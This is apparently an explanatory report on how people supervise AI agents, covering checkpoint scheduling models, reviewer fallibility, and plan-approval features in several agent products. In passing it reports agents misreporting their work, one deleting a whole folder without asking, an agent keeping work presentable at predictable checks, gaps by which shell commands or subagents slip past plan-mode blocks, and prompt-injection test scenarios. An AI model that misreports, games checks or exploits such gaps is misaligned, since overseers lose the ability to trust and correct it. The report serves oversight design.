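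| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected time | Next-best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 | None |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 | After step 4 (2.96) |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 | After step 4 (3.52) |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 | After step 2 (5.50) |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 | After step 1 (7.69) |

The user should check after steps 2 and 5, which would take an expected 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. The early check is worthwhile because the two least reliable steps come first, and a mistake there would spoil every later step.

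According to the paper's summary, the best next checkpoint is 2 from state 1, 3 from state 2 and 5 from state 3. This matches the table only if "state 1" means that the agent is about to carry out step 1, but elsewhere the paper uses the number for a step already done. Someone who took the summary literally would add a check after step 3 and raise the expected time to about 8 units.

The best schedule also depends on small details of the model. If the user checks a single step and finds it wrong, she already knows where the error is, but the formula still includes diagnosis. If it left diagnosis out in such cases, it would be best to check after steps 1, 2 and 5, for an expected 6.91 units. The choices in the last two rows of the table are so close that errors in the estimated probabilities could easily reverse them.

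### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, from a university community, supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task: shopping online (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). Each person did each kind of task under both schedules. The researchers planted errors copied from failures they had seen in real agents, such as picking up a tomato instead of an onion.

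| | Change in time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.54% |
| Shopping | −17.44% |
| Image editing | −7.46% |
| Overcooked | −15.64% |
| Early errors | About −29% |
| Errors in the middle | About −2% |
| Late errors | +4.5% |

On average, a task took 229 seconds with checkpoints and 265 seconds without them. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer recent steps to consider. They also spent 17% less time diagnosing problems and 22% less time redoing work.

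The pattern by location matches the model's prediction. An early check can save almost the whole run if the agent went wrong at the start, but when the error comes near the end, the earlier checks find nothing. *RippleCP* (2026) found a similar limit for software save points, which store a coding agent's state so that it can restart from there after a failure. The first save point saved 100 seconds per task. A second one a step later protected 41.8 seconds of work but made the task 1.1 seconds longer.

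The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. The comparison included only tasks that contained an error and left out each participant's one error-free run. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and checkpoints can only slow those runs down. If checkpoints slowed error-free runs by 4.5%, as they did runs with late errors, the overall saving would fall below 10%.

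Participants also spent 78% of the measured time waiting for the agent to work, 13% confirming and 9% diagnosing. Someone who does other work while waiting may not mind the agent redoing a few steps, but she does mind interruptions, which the model leaves out. If she needs a minute to get back into her work after each checkpoint, a single extra checkpoint takes more of her time than the 36 seconds that participants saved. The saving would be much larger if the agent needed an hour to redo its work.

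After the experiment, 39 people (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work. The participants had nothing else to do, however, and had just seen several runs go wrong.

### What the simulations add

The experiment shows that a few well-placed checkpoints can be better than one final review. It does not show that they are better than approving a plan or checking every step, because it tested neither.

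The researchers partly filled this gap with simulations. They gave every step the same chance of becoming a checkpoint, varied that chance so that runs averaged from about one check to a check at every step, and simulated 5,000 runs for each schedule. Completion time was high with very few or very many checks and lowest in between. The model's schedule took slightly less time than the best random one.

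These simulated runs follow the model's assumptions, so they confirm the calculation but don't test how people behave. A simulated user never gets tired, so checking every step would probably work less well with real users than in the simulation.

In other simulations, the model placed more checks around four steps in the middle of a 16-step task when those steps had a success rate of only 75%. When late steps took longer to confirm, it spread the later checks further apart. When all steps were equally reliable, it checked at nearly every step if the success rate was 70% or less, but only once, at the end, if the rate was 99%.

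An agent that can predict when someone will check its work could keep it presentable at those moments. Random checks took only slightly longer than the best fixed schedule in these simulations, so making checks unpredictable may add little time. Leaving the check before a deletion to chance would still be unsafe.

### How long a supervisor should wait between looks

Thomas Sheridan studied a more general version of this problem in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970). In his model, a supervisor checks a process from time to time and adjusts its controls after each check. Each check has a cost, but the longer the supervisor waits, the less the last adjustment suits the current situation.

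Sheridan used Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before anyone obtains it. The supervisor considers everything the next look might reveal, works out the best response to each possibility, and averages the results, weighted by likelihood. Looking is worthwhile if this average exceeds the result the supervisor expects without looking by enough to justify the time and effort. Information therefore has no value unless it could change what the supervisor does. If the manager would approve the list whatever it contained, a checkpoint after line 3 would waste her time.

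We can derive a rough rule for the interval between checks when all the steps are alike. Suppose each step goes wrong with a small probability e, and the user checks every s steps. Confirming then costs C / s per step. An error will on average be in the middle of the interval, so the user has to inspect about half the steps and the agent has to redo about half. The total cost per step is about:

C / s + e · s · (D + R) / 2

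This is lowest when s = √(2C / (e · (D + R))).

In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations of image editing, a confirmation took 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and redoing it 10 seconds. With a 9% chance of error per step, the rule gives a check about every four steps, which is also the best regular interval for a long task under the full formula. With a 1% chance, it gives one about every twelve steps. So an agent that makes one ninth as many errors needs about a third as many checks. At a 9% error rate, checking every step would take 12.3 seconds of confirming, diagnosing and redoing per finished step, compared with 6.4 seconds when checking every fourth step.

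People don't always choose the best interval between checks. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly changing signal while paying for each look at it. They tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. Anthropic's testers had the opposite problem, as most approved a dangerous command without objecting. This may be because each look at a changing signal provides new information, while most permission prompts don't. The 1972 result also suggests that people may like to check more often than is useful, so the 81% preference for checkpoints doesn't prove that the schedule was right.

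### Adding the cost of lasting harm

These calculations all measure an error by the time it takes to repair. If the agent deletes the wrong accounts and has no backup, it can't redo the step, and the manager can use a check after call 37 only to find out what she has lost. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding money, risk and emotional strain to the model. They also suggest studying checkpoints that are mandatory before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

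Return to the five-step example and make step 5 an irreversible deletion. If the agent deletes the wrong thing, the loss is L units. An extra check after step 4 adds 0.57 units on average, as before, but it now also prevents the loss in the 15% of cases where step 4 went wrong. The extra check is therefore worthwhile if:

0.15 · L > 0.57

That is true for any loss above 3.8 units.

Now suppose the agent gets steps 4 and 5 right 99.9% of the time. The extra check almost always finds nothing, so it takes nearly a full unit, and it prevents the loss in one case in a thousand. It is still worthwhile if L is more than about 1,000 units, a threshold that rises as the agent becomes more reliable. If a unit is one minute, 1,000 units is just under 17 hours, and restoring thousands of customer accounts could easily take longer.

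For a single check just before a consequential step, the rule is to ask if:

q · s · L > C

Here q is the chance that something is wrong in the step or in any of the unverified work it depends on, and s is now the share of such errors that the reviewer catches. If each of the manager's first 35 calls is 99.9% reliable and their errors are independent, there is a 3.4% chance that at least one went wrong before the agent sends the notices.

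*CASEL* (2026) uses a similar calculation to choose among six responses: act, verify, try the action in an isolated environment, ask the user to clarify, ask for approval, or abstain. For each option m, it adds up

p⁽ᵐ⁾ · c + λ · k(m) + μ · q(m)

and picks the lowest total. The first term multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the consequence of a failure, c, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two are the weighted costs of computing and of involving the user. An agent may therefore find that a backup or a trial run on a copy of the database reduces the expected loss more cheaply than a question to the manager.

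Some models only recommend how many actions to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per action when a share a of them runs without review:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h · a · (1 + βa)

In this formula, c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how errors spread through later unreviewed work. In the paper's examples, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78% when h is about a third of c, 8% when h is 80% of c, and zero when h is greater than c. So when errors spread, reviewing nearly every action can be justified even if one review costs more than the expected harm from one unreviewed action.

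But the formula treats all actions alike. If the manager reviewed a random fifth of her forty calls, she would have only a one-in-five chance of seeing the deletion. Which calls she reviews matters more than how many. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends reviewing steps that are hard to reverse, points of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the task. A user who estimates L herself can easily miss the last case, because much of the harm from a wrong deletion falls on the customers.

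Users seem to apply some of these criteria themselves. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants trusted the agent less and wanted confirmation on the task where its action was harder to reverse and visible to others. High stakes alone were not enough, since the task designed to have the highest stakes scored like the low-stakes ones. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

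Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted frequent checks for elaborate tasks such as planning a trip, and few for shopping, which they considered trivial. But the agents often failed at shopping. Users may judge the harm an error would do well but its likelihood poorly, so a designer could combine their estimates of harm with measured error rates.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Manufacturers faced the same placement problem long before AI agents. An item goes through many stages of production, and an unnoticed defect at one stage wastes all later work on the item. Engineers therefore ask where on the line to put inspectors. Early models from the 1960s assumed that an inspector never passed a bad item or rejected a good one.

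Eppen and Hurst dropped the assumption of perfect inspection in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974). Like Zhou and colleagues, they used dynamic programming. At most stages, the best policy is to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but they showed that it isn't always this simple. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* (1982) distinguishes inspectors with known, constant error rates from erratic ones, whose performance varies randomly. A person who approves requests all afternoon is closer to an erratic inspector.

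In the CDCR model, missing an error at a checkpoint reduces the benefit of the check and also misdirects the later search for the error. When the user confirms a state, the program marks every step up to that point as correct. If the manager wrongly approves the list after line 3 and later notices a problem, her diagnosis starts at line 4 and misses the faulty query, which comes earlier.

A second check may help. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives how the odds of an error change when a result passes t checks:

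odds after t checks = ε / (1 − ε) · [a / (1 − b)]ᵗ

Further checks reduce the chance of an error only if each check is more likely to accept a right result than a wrong one. Suppose 10% of lists are wrong, and the manager accepts half of the wrong lists and 90% of the right ones. After she approves a list, the chance that it is wrong is 5.8%. A second approval would lower this to 3.3%, but only if the two checks are independent given whether the list is right, which is unlikely if the same manager does both.

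The manager should therefore check where she can recognize a mistake, which may not be where the time-only model would put the check. She may not understand the query after line 2, but she could notice from the length of the list after line 3 that something is wrong. A later check can be better if it catches more errors and still comes before the notices go out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research on overreliance in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A checkpoint that starts with the number of accounts and states that the deletion is permanent would make checking easier and the consequences clearer.

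### Agents that don't know they are wrong

A schedule also depends on the estimated reliability of each step. Zhou and colleagues warn that benchmark scores can overstate reliability, and recommend estimating it from records of real use instead. Under their model, the recommended schedule for a 16-step task is a single final check if the agent gets 99% of steps right. But if the true rate is 91%, 78% of runs will reach that check with an error.

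An agent's opinion of its own work is not a reliable guide to when the user should be called. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, and when a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. But many wrong results also passed, and the paper's measure of how far a passed check can be trusted averaged only 51.5%. A program that calls the user when the agent reports an error would therefore raise few false alarms but miss many failures.

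An agent's account of what it did can also mislead users. In the grocery task of Zhou and colleagues' first study, an agent said it had added items that were not in the cart at the end. A person who checked only the agent's summary would have approved the order. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to assess the work while it is in progress. Reviewing work in progress helps only if people see the actual cart, or the actual rows in the account task, instead of the agent's description.

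A designer also can't count on the agent to stop before a dangerous step. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the instructions went from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking and reported success. This is one of the paper's selected failures, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but a mandatory check before mass deletions would have caught it.

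Some schedules adapt to what happens during the run. One participant in the 48-person experiment compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work people check until they trust the person. *Cadence* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, with a program as the inspector. It lengthens the interval between inspections by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, each time the agent needs only light guidance, and resets the interval when the inspector has to correct something serious.

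Spacing checkpoints according to past inspection results adjusts well to a changing error rate, but the spacing doesn't depend on what the next step could destroy. Suppose the interval starts at five calls and grows by five after each good inspection, up to a maximum of 20. In the account task, the inspections would come after calls 5, 15 and 30, with the next due after call 50. The agent would send the notices at call 36 and delete the accounts at call 37, during the longest gap of the run, because the earlier inspections had found no problems. The developer would need to add a fixed checkpoint before call 36, however well the agent had done until then.

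## How do agent products combine plan approval with later checks?

Several agent products ask the user to approve a plan and then use other checks while the agent works. They differ mainly in what the agent can do after approval. It may be able to work with almost no further prompts, or it may have to ask before departing from the plan.

### Claude Code

Claude Code's permission modes determine what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in plan mode, the agent can read files, run commands to explore the project, and write a plan. It can't edit the project's files until the user approves that plan, unless they started the session with the option to bypass permission checks.

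Shell commands can also change files, so they need a separate check during planning. Auto mode's classifier normally reviews them. If auto mode is unavailable, the user gets a prompt for every command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands.

When the plan is ready, the user can open it in a text editor and change it. She then has three choices:

- approve the plan and continue in auto mode
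- approve the plan and review each edit herself
- keep planning and tell the agent what to change

When the user answers, she both judges the plan and chooses how closely to supervise the work. In auto mode, the classifier replaces most of the approval prompts, apparently without checking actions against the plan.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which could make it less likely to ask for re-approval. According to Anthropic, the agent still asks when the user's prompt explicitly relies on it to ask. It would therefore help if the support manager wrote "ask me before you continue if the list has more than 500 accounts" in her request.

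An optional setting lets the user approve the plan and clear the planning context in one step. The plan then has to contain everything the agent will need. If the manager mentioned accounts under a legal hold during planning, and the agent left them out of the plan, it may no longer have that information when it builds the list.

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes how plan mode worked in December 2025. The plan was an ordinary text file. The agent was repeatedly told to change nothing else, but it still had its editing tools, and Ronacher found no other enforcement. Anthropic's documentation from September 2026 describes edits as blocked, so the company has apparently strengthened the enforcement since.

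The instructions he found also limited the plan to the agent's recommended approach. This makes the plan quicker to read, but unlike someone who plans with TRIPS, the user doesn't learn which alternatives the agent rejected.

### xAI's coding agent

A user of xAI's coding agent can have it approve actions automatically, but xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) specifies that neither the automatic setting nor "always-approve" skips the plan review. Until the user approves the plan, the product rejects edits to any other file. She can comment on individual lines, ask for changes, or approve the plan with her comments attached.

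xAI documents two gaps in the block. It covers the editing tools but not the shell, so a shell command can still write to a file. It also doesn't cover subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the job. Subagents inherit the user's permission setting, so with always-approve on, one could change files before the user has seen the plan.

When plan mode ends, the earlier permission setting returns. If that setting is always-approve, the manager would review the six lines of the plan, and call 37 would then delete the accounts without prompting her. The plan review matters more for her than for someone who also confirms individual actions, but both get the same review screen.

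xAI recommends plan mode for unclear requirements, ambiguous designs and large restructurings. It advises against it for obvious bug fixes, renames and changes that can be made in only one way.

### A browser agent that works within its plan

Claude in Chrome operates a web browser for the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the classic version of its side panel, in manual mode, shows a plan that names the websites the agent will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, the agent works independently within it. The agent must ask before using another website, departing from the plan, downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Some actions, such as purchases, remain prohibited regardless of what the user approves.

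This almost uses the plan as a grant of permission. Software can easily enforce the list of websites, but an approach written in ordinary language is harder to enforce, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the product detects departures from it. The list wouldn't prevent the agent from applying the wrong filter on an approved website.

The newer panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, doesn't produce a plan for approval. The agent may ask a question or two before it starts work. In manual mode it asks before each action, but the default is automatic approval, in which a safety check reviews actions and blocks any it flags as unsafe. Anthropic has kept plan review in its coding agent but dropped it from the newer version of its browser agent. The guide gives no reason, but web pages may be too hard to plan for, as the poor results of fixed plans on computer screens suggest.

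In late August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited the agent from permanently deleting emails, files or messages. A later version allows these deletions with the user's explicit permission. This step-level check applies even in the mode that skips other approvals, whether or not there was a plan.

### Joint planning and action guards in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype, combines a plan review with approval of selected actions. If a request is unclear, the lead agent asks a question before it writes a plan. The user can edit the plan, ask for another or accept it, and work begins only after the user accepts.

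The lead agent repeatedly assesses its progress during the work. If it judges that the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one for the user to approve. This re-approval depends on a language model detecting that the plan has failed. The faulty login query causes no error, so it probably wouldn't trigger a new plan.

The action guards work separately from the plan. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Actions labeled always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need approval, and those labeled never irreversible, such as scrolling, don't. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. The model therefore doesn't have to judge every action, and it can't waive an approval that the developer has made mandatory.

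| Product | Before plan approval | After plan approval | What still needs the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, continuing in auto mode | No edits to the project | A classifier reviews actions | Mainly actions covered by her own "ask" rules |
| Claude Code, continuing manually | No edits to the project | The agent asks as it works | Edits and most commands |
| xAI's coding agent | No edits with the editing tools | Her earlier permission setting returns | Depends on that setting |
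| Claude in Chrome, classic panel | No work on the task | The agent works within the plan | New websites, departures from the plan, sensitive actions |
| Magentic-UI | No work on the task | The agent carries out the steps | Irreversible or risky actions, new plans |

*Magentic-UI* tested its joint planning with two simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other was GPT-4o with added information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it.

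| Setup | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | None |
| With the stronger simulated user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With the informed simulated user | 51.9% | 10% |

The agents gained 21.6 percentage points from the informed user while rarely interrupting it. However, in 18% of tasks the agents failed to produce an answer and the simulated user, whose information often contained the correct one, answered instead. The user also accidentally revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agents did answer, or about 5% of all tasks. In the worst case, these two effects explain the entire gain. They probably explain less, since some of the user's answers will have been wrong, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the benefit of better plans.

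The stronger simulated user may have helped little more than running the agents on the smarter model, o4-mini, would have. Agents running on o4-mini solved 42.5% of a different set of GAIA tasks without any user. Simulated users also read every plan they receive, which real users may not.

*Magentic-UI* also reports a safety test with 24 attack scenarios, such as fake browser updates and web pages with instructions aimed at AI agents. None of the attacks succeeded against the default configuration. That configuration also isolates the agents from the user's computer and gives them a separate browser, so the result doesn't show how much the approval prompts contributed. Even if such attacks succeeded 10% of the time, a test of 24 would show no successes about 8% of the time.

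In a study with 12 people, participants often edited the plan to add their own preferences. Four said that the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't include their changes. Half of the participants found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two wanted more prompts than were strictly needed. Three found it excessive to request a change to the plan and then approve the changed plan. Four wanted an option besides yes and no when the agent asked about an action. With only those two options, a user who sees the right action with one wrong detail has to refuse it and explain separately.

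### How 17 developers supervise their agents

Product features don't show how people use them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Almost all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight:

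| Kind of oversight | What developers did | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Control set beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Felt they had little real control and knew little about how the agent worked |
| Joint planning | Drafted plans with the agent, split up tasks and supplied pieces of code | Didn't know how much detail the agent needed or how to put it into words |
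| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs and stopped runs that took unusually long | The agent's explanations could be wrong, and it was hard to redirect |
| Later review | Read the changed code and ran tests | Found unfamiliar code hard to understand and had to review it again after each fix |

One developer gave the example of a route from X to Y that stops at T. An agent might write code for that single stop, even though the developer wanted a setting for how long any stop should last. The plan would mention the stop and look correct. To prevent the mistake, the developer has to explain what the feature is for.

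Developers rarely watched their agents work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already split the work into small tasks that agents finished quickly and that were easy to check afterwards. If so, planning replaced some of the monitoring. One developer also found that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. That makes it much more attractive to correct an agent early.

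How much developers reviewed later depended on the task. One approved every line of code for a large shared system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many used shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming summaries, or trusting the agent because they didn't know the programming library it used. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two models can easily make the same mistake.

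Records of code changes also suggest that the last check is often light. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. Of these, 79.1% showed no exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. Feedback exchanges or reviewer changes appeared in 29 of 49 requests from GitHub Copilot and 25 of 107 from Devin, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI Codex.

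The 79.1% can include changes that someone reviewed, because a reviewer can read every line and approve a change without leaving a comment. Developers may also have corrected the code inside the agent product before submitting it, and this could explain much of the difference between agents. The sample contains only accepted changes, which are the ones least likely to have needed corrections.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

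Anthropic's usage records cover far more people than these interviews. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent work with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Anthropic's own text, which The Greek Courier republished as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%.

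Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with beginners approving each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

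Part of the increase may come from how people object. Someone who confirms each action can stop the agent by answering no, whereas someone who approves automatically has to interrupt it, so the total number of objections could have stayed the same. But by a rough calculation, automatic approval could explain the whole increase only if people using it interrupted in about 21% of turns and everyone else in only 1%. Experienced users probably also gave the agent harder tasks and recognized trouble sooner. People who found the product frustrating may have left before they became experienced.

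The data doesn't show how many interruptions prevented harm. A user may interrupt because the agent is about to delete something or because she has remembered another request. The data also predates the switch to auto mode as the default. Many beginners now start with the supervision style that earlier users adopted gradually, but without the hundreds of sessions in which those users could learn to recognize problems.

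### The case against plan modes

Some developers think approving a plan first makes supervision worse. In *Unsupervised Work* (2026), a developer writing as crisu83 describes an agent that disappears for thirty seconds and returns with fifteen numbered steps. The user checks that the beginning and end sound right and approves the rest unread. She still can't see the agent's decisions, but she has now agreed to them. When the finished code looks wrong, she may wonder whether this is what she approved and hesitate to object.

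crisu83 mentions an agent that passed instructions between parts of a program as plain text instead of structured data. The program worked, so nothing drew attention to the choice, and undoing it later took nearly a week. A plan might have included that decision in one of fifteen steps, where a hurried reader could easily have missed it.

The post's claim that every developer skims plans is too strong, given how often users reject them in Anthropic's data. The post also provides no measurements, and its author builds a coding agent without a plan mode. Approving a plan could plausibly make people reluctant to object, although people who could edit plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* became less confident in them. People who only click "approve" may react differently from people who have edited the plan.

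Kellogg, in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, worries more about what people discuss while planning. He gave 10 to 15 job candidates the same small programming task and let them use any AI tools. The more time they spent planning, the longer and more complex their implementations were. He calls the correlation almost perfect but admits he doesn't know the cause.

He attributes this to people and agents choosing technologies before they understand the problem. Someone who wants to search her meeting notes can end up with five services and several databases, because each suggestion sounds professional and the agent will do the work. In the account task, the agent might propose a scheduling system and a dashboard before anyone has asked what "inactive" means, and the manager could then spend her review on the dashboard rather than the definition.

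But the candidates chose how long to plan, and those who wanted to build something elaborate would have planned for longer. Kellogg also gives no figures for time or complexity. His advice, which doesn't depend on the correlation, is to tell the agent who will use the product, what usually breaks and which unusual cases have caused trouble. For the manager, that would include the customers whose software connects every night without a login.

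### Why people still plan first

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who had practical reasons for planning. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project. Another found it easier to settle the design first than to change finished code. A plan gave the agent one set of decisions to follow and divided the work into smaller pieces for the developer to check.

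Users may also know something that the agent doesn't, which lets them correct its plan even if they are no better at planning. *Magentic-UI* gives the example of a user asking an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger can correct the plan in a few seconds.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of the critical posts suggest. crisu83 wants plans to come from a conversation in which the agent raises uncertain choices one at a time. Ronacher doesn't use plan mode, but he has the agent ask him questions and then revises a shared file with it until he is satisfied. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also questioned their agents' plans. One would ask why the code needed two classes or why the agent had arranged the folders as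 it had, and another wrote the central code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding the task.

Claude Code and xAI's agent both allow this kind of planning, since a user can send a plan back as often as she likes. She can also approve the first version without reading it, and the agent then starts work with the same permissions it would have after an hour of discussion.
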